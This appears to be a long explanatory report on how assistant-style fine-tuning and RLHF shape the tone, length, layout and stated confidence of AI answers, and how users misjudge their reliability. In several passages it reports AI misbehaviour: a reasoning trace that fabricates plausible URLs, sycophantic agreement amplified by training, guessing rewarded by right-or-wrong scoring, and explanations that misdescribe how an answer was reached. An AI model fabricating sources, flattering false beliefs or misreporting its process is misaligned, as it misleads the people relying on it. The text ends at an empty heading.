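# How assistant-style fine-tuning shapes the way AI models present their answers, and how users misread them

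## How a language model becomes an assistant, and what there is to misread

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chat assistants all begin as text predictors. Their developers then train them further, partly on records of which answers people liked, until they reply to questions as a helpful assistant would. This further training, called assistant-style fine-tuning, changes both the content of answers and their presentation, including how sure they sound, how long they are, and whether they are written as a paragraph or as a list with headings.

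Readers rely on those features to decide what to believe, much as they would with a human expert. Whether this serves them well with a fine-tuned model is an empirical question. To answer it, we need to know something about how the model was trained and what a reader could get wrong.

### One question, two models

Asked "What is the capital of France?", a fine-tuned model replies that it is Paris. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may not answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical continuation: more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in quizzes. The model might also continue the text as a forum thread, with a joke or a complaint from the next poster. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models usually repeat the question,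 invent further questions, add background, or answer in a form that people find unhelpful.

Lambert also prints real outputs from two models given the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base began with George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from that model, named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

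Both outputs contain the right name. The first surrounds it with stray text, which at least gives the reader a reason to be careful. The second reads like an encyclopedia entry, and probably would have even if the name had been wrong. Lin and colleagues compared such pairs of models token by token and found that the differences were concentrated in stylistic words.

### From examples to rewards

Developers start by choosing a format in which markers label each passage as background instructions, the user's words or the assistant's reply. Every prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in the training examples an answer always follows that marker.

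The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Trainers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model to make each successive token of those answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard early account and describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

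Imitation teaches the form of a good answer more reliably than the judgement behind it. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on thousands of records of experts using a search engine. The experts searched, noticed when the results were thin, and searched again. The model learned to write tidy queries and confident answers. On a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

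The next stage needs preference data, meaning records of which of two answers someone judged better. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the team gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training pushes the numbers to satisfy

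P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs. The reward model predicted the preferences of contractors it had trained on 72% of the time, and those of contractors it had not met 70% of the time. So the number is an estimate of a taste on which the judges themselves split about one time in four.

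Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. What the algorithm maximises is roughly

r(answer) − β × ln(p_new / p_SFT)

where the two p's are the probabilities that the new model and the SFT model give to the answer. The second term is a penalty for drift. If the new model has become ten times as likely to produce some answer, that answer loses about 2.3β points. Without a penalty of this sort, the model tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons.

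Neither formula contains a term for truth. Truth affects training to the extent that the contractors noticed and rewarded it, as does style. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

Current pipelines keep most of this and add to it. Many replace some of the human judges with AI ones. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data is consistent but carries biases that can spread through the whole model. Some developers have an AI judge grade answers against a written checklist for each prompt. Others skip the separate reward model and train directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

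The larger addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by comparing a sum with an answer key or running code against tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that learned reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while checkers are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. Most questions about health, history or a dispute with a landlord have no such checker. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, therefore uses a learned reward model for open-ended quality. Even in mathematics, a program that compares the final number with a key does not grade the text around that number.

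Developers also adjust presentation on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open pipeline of SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards. For the general chat model, the developers altered the preference data to favour concise replies. The *Rufus-Air* recipe lowers the score of over-long answers that would otherwise have scored above zero. The length of a modern assistant's answer is therefore partly a side effect of judges' preferences and partly a deliberate choice by developers.

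### What counts as presentation

Presentation covers the features of an answer that can vary while its claims stay the same. Lambert has a neat example, in which a user is panicking about a talk the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other first says that the situation sounds stressful, then recommends a practice run and some rest. The advice is nearly identical and the tone is very different. The features that matter most for the evidence are these:

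- tone and warmth
- stated confidence, which an answer conveys through epistemic markers such as "certainly" or "I'm not sure"
- length
- layout, including headings, bullet points and bold type
- agreement with the user, which becomes sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts support
- explanations, citations and reasoning traces (the intermediate text that many models write before the final answer)

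Presentation is harder to separate from content than the definition suggests. Lambert's other example compares a one-sentence answer about sleep with a long one that has headings and numbered steps, but also more advice. A reader who prefers the long answer may be responding to the layout or to the extra content, and only an experiment that holds the claims fixed can separate the two effects. Explanations are even harder to classify, because they contain additional claims about why the answer is right or how the model reached it.

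### Misreading reliability

Two slips in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model released in September 2024 and now long out of date, illustrate the two mistakes a reader can make. According to the news site Futurism, one trace marked an answer as uncertain, but the answer given to the user was confident. Anyone who trusted that tone would have misread the answer's reliability, meaning how likely it was to be right. Another trace, about a list of references, included the line "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". A user who saw the finished links would naturally assume that the system had looked the pages up. That is a misreading of process, a false belief about how the answer was produced.

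Reliability is the easier of the two to measure. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 100 at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for those is zero, and the average gap over all 200 answers is 10 points. The same calculation works for people. Readers who feel 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time are overconfident by 20 points, whatever confidence the model stated.

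A model's confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that attaches "70% sure" to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help users find the 30% of answers that are wrong. That requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Users' trust in a system can also differ from their reliance on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. Reliance is behaviour, such as using an answer. People who are short of time may rely on a system they distrust. Overreliance, in the narrow sense, is accepting or acting on a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident prose encourages it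 by leading users to confuse polish with reliability. People who distrust machines can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

It matters which of these a study measures. Suppose, for example, that a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and three readers decide which to accept.

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct judgements |
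|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Swayed by confident wording | 68 of 70 | 26 of 30 | 94 | 72 |
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100 | 70 |

The second reader accepts 24 more answers than the first but is worse at judging them. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a reader takes to be right, rises from 33% to 87%. A study that counted only acceptances would record a gain in trust or "user satisfaction" and miss the rise in wrong answers accepted.

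Counting only correct judgements can also mislead. Suppose the model improves until 95 of its 100 answers are right. A careful reader who accepts 75 of those and one of the five wrong ones makes 79 correct judgements. A reader who accepts everything makes 95, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all. Blind acceptance scores well when the model is nearly always right, and all its errors fall on the few answers that are wrong. The useful studies therefore report acceptance of right answers and of wrong answers separately.

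### Misreading process

A language model can give a correct answer and a false explanation of how it reached it. A person explaining how they added 47 and 38 will probably mention carrying a one. Research summarised by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, found that language models instead represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that adds using circular representations of numbers. If such a model answers 85 and then says it carried the one, the sum is right, but the model very likely used a different method.

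The explanation may still be a valid argument for the answer, and a reader can check it, but it is wrong as a report of how the model got there. The model produces the sum and the sentence about the sum in separate predictions. Ordinary RLHF does little to make the sentence describe the earlier computation accurately, since the reward model scores the text and has no access to the network's internal workings. Anthropic raises the same doubt about its Claude models, asking whether their written steps are the steps they took or a plausible argument for a conclusion already reached.

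Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a way of thinking about this. On their account the assistant is a character, and the network produces whatever text that character would plausibly produce. Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, puts yes-or-no questions to it, gives up and asks what the object was. The model names one that fits all its answers. If the user has the last reply regenerated, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. No object was there from the start; the model produced the "reveal" on the spot, as the game required. (Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden scratchpad would fix this, and a model with a reasoning trace can indeed write the object down first.)

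The same view separates some kinds of error that look alike to users. A model whose training data ends before the 2022 World Cup may name France as the reigning champions, and will repeat that answer each time the user asks. A model that is making something up tends to give a different answer each time. A user who reads only one reply sees an equally confident assistant in both cases.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models with a prompt that sets the scene, and they say that the effect of fine-tuning on their metaphor is unclear. Heavy training may fix the character so firmly that the distinction between the role and the network no longer matters much. The practical advice for readers still applies, though. "I think" is first of all something a helpful assistant would say, and it is evidence about reliability only if the model's answers are less accurate when the phrase appears.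 "I checked" is a more definite claim. When an assistant uses a search engine, the model writes a request, other software runs it, and the results go into the text that the model continues from. The conversation log will show whether this happened.

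## Why training on approval should change presentation

The formulas of RLHF contain no term for style, so if this training makes answers longer or more confident, the people who compare answers must favour those traits, the reward model must learn that preference, and optimisation must amplify it. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

### From a hurried rater to a reward

Suppose a contractor has to rank nine answers to a question about medieval trade. The contractor can see layout and tone at a glance, but checking the dates in all nine might take an hour. A rater with a long queue will therefore tend to rely on style. Lambert adds that the criteria developers think to give raters often don't cover biases such as a taste for flattery. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that both human judges and GPT-4 favour longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an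 affirmative tone.

A preference for lists can lead raters to reward wrong answers if they miss too many errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time in human preference data. Suppose a correct answer is in plain prose and a wrong one is in a neat list. If raters who spot the error pick the correct answer, and the others pick the list 65.5% of the time, the wrong answer wins most comparisons unless raters spot the error at least 24% of the time. If they spot it half the time, the wrong answer wins 33% of comparisons.

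The reward model learns from these choices through the formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Turned round, it gives the difference in reward that a record of choices implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of comparisons that A wins. With P = 0.655 and all else equal, the list earns about 0.64 more than the plain answer.

Style probably also carries over to new prompts more easily than accuracy does. A reward model can detect a list in an answer on any subject, but it can penalise a wrong date only if it has learned the right one. This is a good reason to expect training to preserve raters' layout preferences better than their factual corrections, though the formula doesn't prove it.

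### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Given the reward and the drift penalty described earlier, with β as the penalty's weight, the ideal result of RLHF for a prompt x and an answer y is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model's probability for the answer, π* is the probability after training, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger factor.

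If a model uses lists in 20% of its answers before training, the odds of a list are one to four. A reward gap of 0.64 multiplies those odds by exp(0.64/β).

| β | Odds of a list multiplied by | Share of lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 0.1 | about 600 | 99% |

The raters' taste is the same in every row. A model that mirrored it would write lists 65.5% of the time, which the formula gives at a β of about 0.32. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call such mirroring "preference matching" and show that standard RLHF doesn't aim for it. With no penalty, a split of 51 to 49 among raters becomes 100 to 0 in the model. The penalty softens this, but it also makes the result depend on where the model started. A model that starts at 80% lists, for example, ends at 88% with a β of 1. A perfect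 reward model would not remove the mismatch, because the mismatch comes from the objective.

The percentages in the table assume that there are only two sorts of answer, that every list scores exactly 0.64 above every plain answer, that the reward model has unlimited data, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training departs from all of these assumptions. Some of the lists that raters preferred may also have had better content, in which case the gap due to layout alone is smaller. Developers can also stop training early or penalise length. The table therefore illustrates the direction of the effect and how it arises, but it is not a forecast for any product.

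### When agreement with the user grows

More lists may do no harm. Agreement with a user's mistake usually does, and here the theory is more developed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts that convey a false belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Each possible answer either endorses the belief or doesn't. If the starting model endorses it with probability p, ideal training changes that probability by

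p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over endorsing answers, m₀ is the average over the rest, and Z is the average over all answers. The list calculation is a special case in which every answer of one sort has the same reward.

If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify. Otherwise, whether endorsement rises or falls depends on whether m₁ exceeds m₀. Under light optimisation, the type of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under heavy optimisation, rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the outcome. Suppose that every endorsing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, the remaining tenth score 5, and the model initially endorses the belief half the time. Under light optimisation (β = 10), endorsement rises to 51%. Under heavy optimisation (β = 1), it falls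 to 15%, because the high-scoring corrections become much more likely.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in average reward to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, endorsing answers earn more on average whenever their average log-odds of beating a correction are positive. Winning most comparisons isn't enough. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than that of corrections, because the tenth answer must have a very low score to lose so often. If the model fits poorly, endorsing answers are guaranteed a higher average reward only when the raters' average preference for them, in log-odds, is large relative to the model's error.

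Raters may favour agreement because an agreeable answer feels kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Given the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when users rate the answers to their own prompts, as they do when a chat product collects thumbs-up ratings.

The researchers also checked how often endorsing the user's view earns a higher average reward than correcting it, which is the condition for amplifying sycophancy. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with small public reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The endorsing and correcting answers were generated with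 different instructions and may have differed in tone as well as agreement, so some of the reward difference could come from an encouraging style.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Besides pressure from raters, models face pressure from benchmark scores, which developers use to choose between them, and from automatic checks, which many developers now use in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's situation to an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who wants the highest mark should guess rather than leave a blank.

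If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a one-in-a-hundred guess is worth making. If each wrong answer instead loses L points, the guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score for answering, compared with zero for abstaining.

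| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The penalties of 1, 3 and 9 move the threshold for answering to 50%, 75% and 90%.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, but if each error loses a point, it averages −0.56 and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05. When the researchers told both models that errors carried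 no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came more from abstaining than from a lack of knowledge.

The same rule can discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models, having each model generate two answers and abstain if they disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but the same responses raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions place unhelpful replies below fair ones that contain hallucinations. Calibration also gets little attention. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion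 in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. An answer key that checks only the final answer gives "probably 1912" the same mark as "1912", so the pressure to drop "probably" must come mainly from judges who read the wording.

### Are such systems indifferent to truth?

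DeVilling (2025) makes a broader claim in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that RLHF produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, but without any intention behind it. Frankfurt distinguished liars, who must keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. For example, a model with no access to shipping records might tell a customer that a parcel should arrive in three to five business days. On DeVilling's account, the training has worked as designed, because raters penalise admissions of ignorance and their preferences encode satisfaction rather than truth. As a result, "truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer more accurate does not increase its reward.

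That last premise is wrong if taken literally. If two answers are identical in style, and raters notice the error in only one comparison out of ten and choose at random in the rest, the right answer wins 55% of the time. That implies a reward gap of 0.20. At a β of 0.1, a model that began with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would end up right 88% of the time. Optimisation enlarges a weak preference for truth as it does a weak preference for lists, provided the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some evidence shows that reward models sometimes can. Those that Shapira and colleagues tested scored correction higher on most prompts, and Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and related methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

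A reward that ignored truth completely would not by itself remove the starting model's tendency to give true answers. In the formula for the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the starting model gave them. If the starting model was three times as likely to give the true answer as the false one, the trained model is too. Training shifts those odds towards the false answer when its style is more pleasing.

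The premise that raters punish uncertainty needs evidence, and some of DeVilling's is weak. In one study the essay cites, evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to those of physicians, but nobody assessed accuracy separately, so we can't tell from the study whether the chatbot's answers were any less accurate.

DeVilling is more convincing about wording. A model's internal probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", the user never sees them. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that training on approval should favour truth where raters can check it, and do much less for truth, or for honest wording about doubt, where they can't.

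### What the theory leaves open

A change in presentation may help readers. Raters would produce the same gap of 0.64 if they chose lists because lists made instructions easier to follow. The theory can therefore predict that models will use more lists, but only tests on users can show whether the lists help people judge the answers.

Rewards for checkable answers make current models even harder to predict. A program that scores code by running tests gives no credit for warmth or layout, so it should push models less toward style and more toward accuracy. But if it gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", it encourages guessing, as an exam with the same scoring would. Developers can change this by giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.3 points and a correct answer earns 1, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 30% likely to be right. *Rewarding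 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

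## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can test the theory directly by giving the same prompts to a base model and to the assistant its developer made from it. Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral have published both versions of some models, so outside researchers can run this comparison, though mostly on small models. Any difference reflects fine-tuning as a whole, because a published assistant has usually gone through SFT, preference training and other stages.

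### Which words change

Lin and colleagues developed an influential version of the comparison in 2023. They had the tuned model write an answer by choosing its most probable token at each step. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

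In a comparison of the 7B version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens the chat version produced were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining 7.8%, or about 23 tokens in a 300-token answer, counted as shifted. Typical shifted tokens were "Thank", "However", "sorry", the start of "Remember", and the "1" that opens a numbered list. In an answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the breed's size were not shifted.

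Shifts were most common near the start of an answer. Given a polite opening, the base model mostly continued as the tuned model would. Lin and colleagues also found that, in their evaluation, strong base models matched or beat some tuned ones when prompted with a few instructions and three well-styled example answers. Much of the assistant's manner was therefore already available in the base model.

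The count of shifted tokens can understate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base model never writes its own answer in this test and a single shifted token can change the rest of an answer. An answer that opens with "Yes" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "However". The count also doesn't include changes in confidence that leave the top-ranked token the same. If the base model's top token has a 40% chance and the tuned model gives it 99%, the position still counts as unshifted.

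### Reasoning does not fit the picture

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long reasoning trace before its answer. They took responses from a 32B model that DeepSeek had trained this way and counted how often a 1.5B model would have chosen a different token. When the small model was an ordinary base model or assistant, disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. By contrast, disagreement between an ordinary assistant and its base model fell and stayed low.

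The difference in size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.5B reasoning model from the same family agreed closely with the large one from the start.

The words on which the models disagreed still look stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", mostly at the beginning of sentences. "Thank you for asking" can be removed from an answer without loss, but in a reasoning trace "wait" may be part of how the model reaches the answer. It can lead the model to recheck a step, and "perhaps" can introduce an idea to try. Li and colleagues used this by having the large model begin sentences and a small model take over once the two agreed. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the combination kept 86–100% of the large model's performance and cut theoretical computation by 30–50%.

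### Markdown and register

Chat models often write in markdown, a plain-text notation where a hash sign marks a heading and an asterisk can mark a bullet point. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that this habit carries over into ordinary prose as heavy use of em dashes. Freeburg asked twelve tuned models for 1,000-word essays, with and without an instruction to avoid all markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, bullets and bold type, but GPT-4.1's use of em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

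Those figures compare finished assistants with one another, so they can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. In Freeburg's only matched pair, Llama 3.1 8B, markdown and em dashes both fell after fine-tuning rather than rising. The base model produced 28 markdown features and four em dashes in about 8,200 words, while the tuned model produced five markdown features and no em dashes in about 9,200. The sample is small, at ten essays per version, but it suggests that frequent markdown can come from the original training text and that a developer can reduce it.

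Register, the kind of language that suits a situation, is harder to measure. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gave models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. It scored the texts on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 grammatical features. One dimension runs from involved, speech-like prose to dense, informational prose, and most models wrote closer to the informational end than the human authors did.

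The base version of Llama 3.1 405B stayed closest to the human texts overall. Its drift was about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The tuned version gave some quite different texts almost the same scores. GPT-4.5 continued a memoir about hope with "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope", where the human author had written much more plainly.

Some of the gap between base and tuned models may come from the prompt. Base models simply continued the text, but tuned models tended to summarise or evaluate it, so Milička and colleagues told the tuned models to continue in the same style. Instructions alone can change a model's register. GPT-3.5's style changed considerably when the researchers gave it the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The result also covers only English, since Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 failed to produce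 usable Czech.

### Four pairs and a null result

Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that fine-tuning is not the source of the familiar AI style. Mahapatra measured how often 24 features, from headings to the phrase "delve into", appeared in 1,000 essay-like outputs per model. Each feature's rate was divided by its rate in a large sample of human text, and the 24 ratios were then averaged. An average of 1 would match human usage.

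| Pair | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-values don't support Mahapatra's conclusion that fine-tuning neither creates nor worsens the style. A p-value of 0.26 means that, if fine-tuning made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. It doesn't mean that fine-tuning probably made no difference. With only four pairs, a simple test that counts just the direction of each change would have given a p-value of 0.125 even if all four had risen.

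If we count each pair as one observation and average the changes on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate is that fine-tuning roughly triples the average ratio. The 95% interval runs from about half to about 17 times the original ratio, so the data are compatible with both a sizeable reduction and a very large increase.

The averages are also sensitive to single features. Headings are so rare in the human text used for OLMo that they account for about 84% of the tuned model's average. In the only pair whose average fell after fine-tuning, "delve into" accounts for about 60% of the base model's average. The Mistral pair compares different versions, a v0.3 base model and a v0.2 assistant.

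The study better supports the narrower claim that base models asked for an essay already use many of these features heavily. Mahapatra attributes this to context, since formal essays contain more headings and stock connectives than human text in general. Recent base models may also have learned this style from text that earlier assistants wrote. Milička and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama and Mistral, so they valued davinci-002, a base model that predates most such text. If base models did learn the style this way, comparing them with their tuned versions will understate how much of it originally came from fine-tuning.

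### Confidence inside the model and in its words

The results on calibration are more consistent if internal confidence and stated confidence are kept separate. Internal confidence is the probability that the network gives to an answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice question. Stated confidence is the number or phrase that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Chat users normally see only what the model writes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly on the other.

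In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured internal confidence in six pairs of base and fine-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They also ran each tuned model with and without the markers that label the turns of a chat, to separate the effects of training and format. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

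| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (internal) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tuned, without chat markers | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Tuned, with chat markers | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Fine-tuning made the models slightly more accurate and much worse calibrated, and most of the damage was present without the chat format.

A model's internal confidence can rise after fine-tuning even when its accuracy doesn't. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked models to classify causal claims from medical abstracts into four types. Pythia, a family of base models, and Dolly, its instruction-tuned descendant, both scored near chance. But calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 13 points for the 7B Pythia and 36 for the 7B Dolly, and 15 and 56 for the 12B versions.

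Stated confidence gives a more mixed picture. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three pairs of 7B and 8B models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model chose an answer and then gave a percentage for the chance that it was right. These are the average calibration errors over the nine combinations:

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 4.9 points | 13.2 points |
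| Stated confidence | 31.2 points | 24.7 points |

The internal error rose in all nine cases, while the stated error fell in six. Stated confidence also rose in all nine, and whether this improved calibration depended on how the model's stated confidence compared with its accuracy before tuning. On grade-school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% right both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. Its calibration improved because its confidence went from 33 points too low to 8 points too high. On MMLU, its stated confidence rose from 48% to 92%, while its accuracy rose only from 64% to 68%. Its calibration got worse on that test because its confidence went from 16 points too low to 23 points too high.

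Not every tuned model overstates its confidence. On a set of common-sense questions, the tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B got 82.5% right but gave an average confidence of 39%. In these studies, the models' internal probabilities fit the claim that fine-tuning makes models overconfident, but the confidence they express in writing does not always fit it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report much larger errors for stated percentages, averaging 39 points for base models and 61 for tuned ones in chat format. They asked models about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. A model that gives 80% to every option has an error of 55 points when asked about all four, because only a quarter of the options are right. If its own choices are right 80% of the time, it has no error when asked only about those. The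 higher figures therefore show how readily tuned models endorse a wrong answer put in front of them, while the lower ones are closer to what happens when a user asks an assistant how sure it is of its reply.

### The model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether it matters whose answer it is. They showed tuned models a question with an answer, placing that answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked for a confidence. The models gave higher confidence to the answer in the assistant's turn on all three measures:

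- by 16 points on average for the internal probability of the word "true"
- by 18 points for stated percentages
- by 27 points for phrases on a scale from "very low" to "very high"

The gap also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures.

A sycophantic model would do the opposite and rate the user's answer more highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is good. If so, it mistakes inserted answers for its own, because in the MMLU test the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn. Some of the gap may come from wording, since the question about percentages used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The researchers ran this test only on tuned models, so it doesn't show that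 fine-tuning created the bias.

The finding suggests a simple remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. On MMLU, this cut calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure. It mostly lowers the scores, though, and is less useful for finding mistakes because the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

### Confidence and variety

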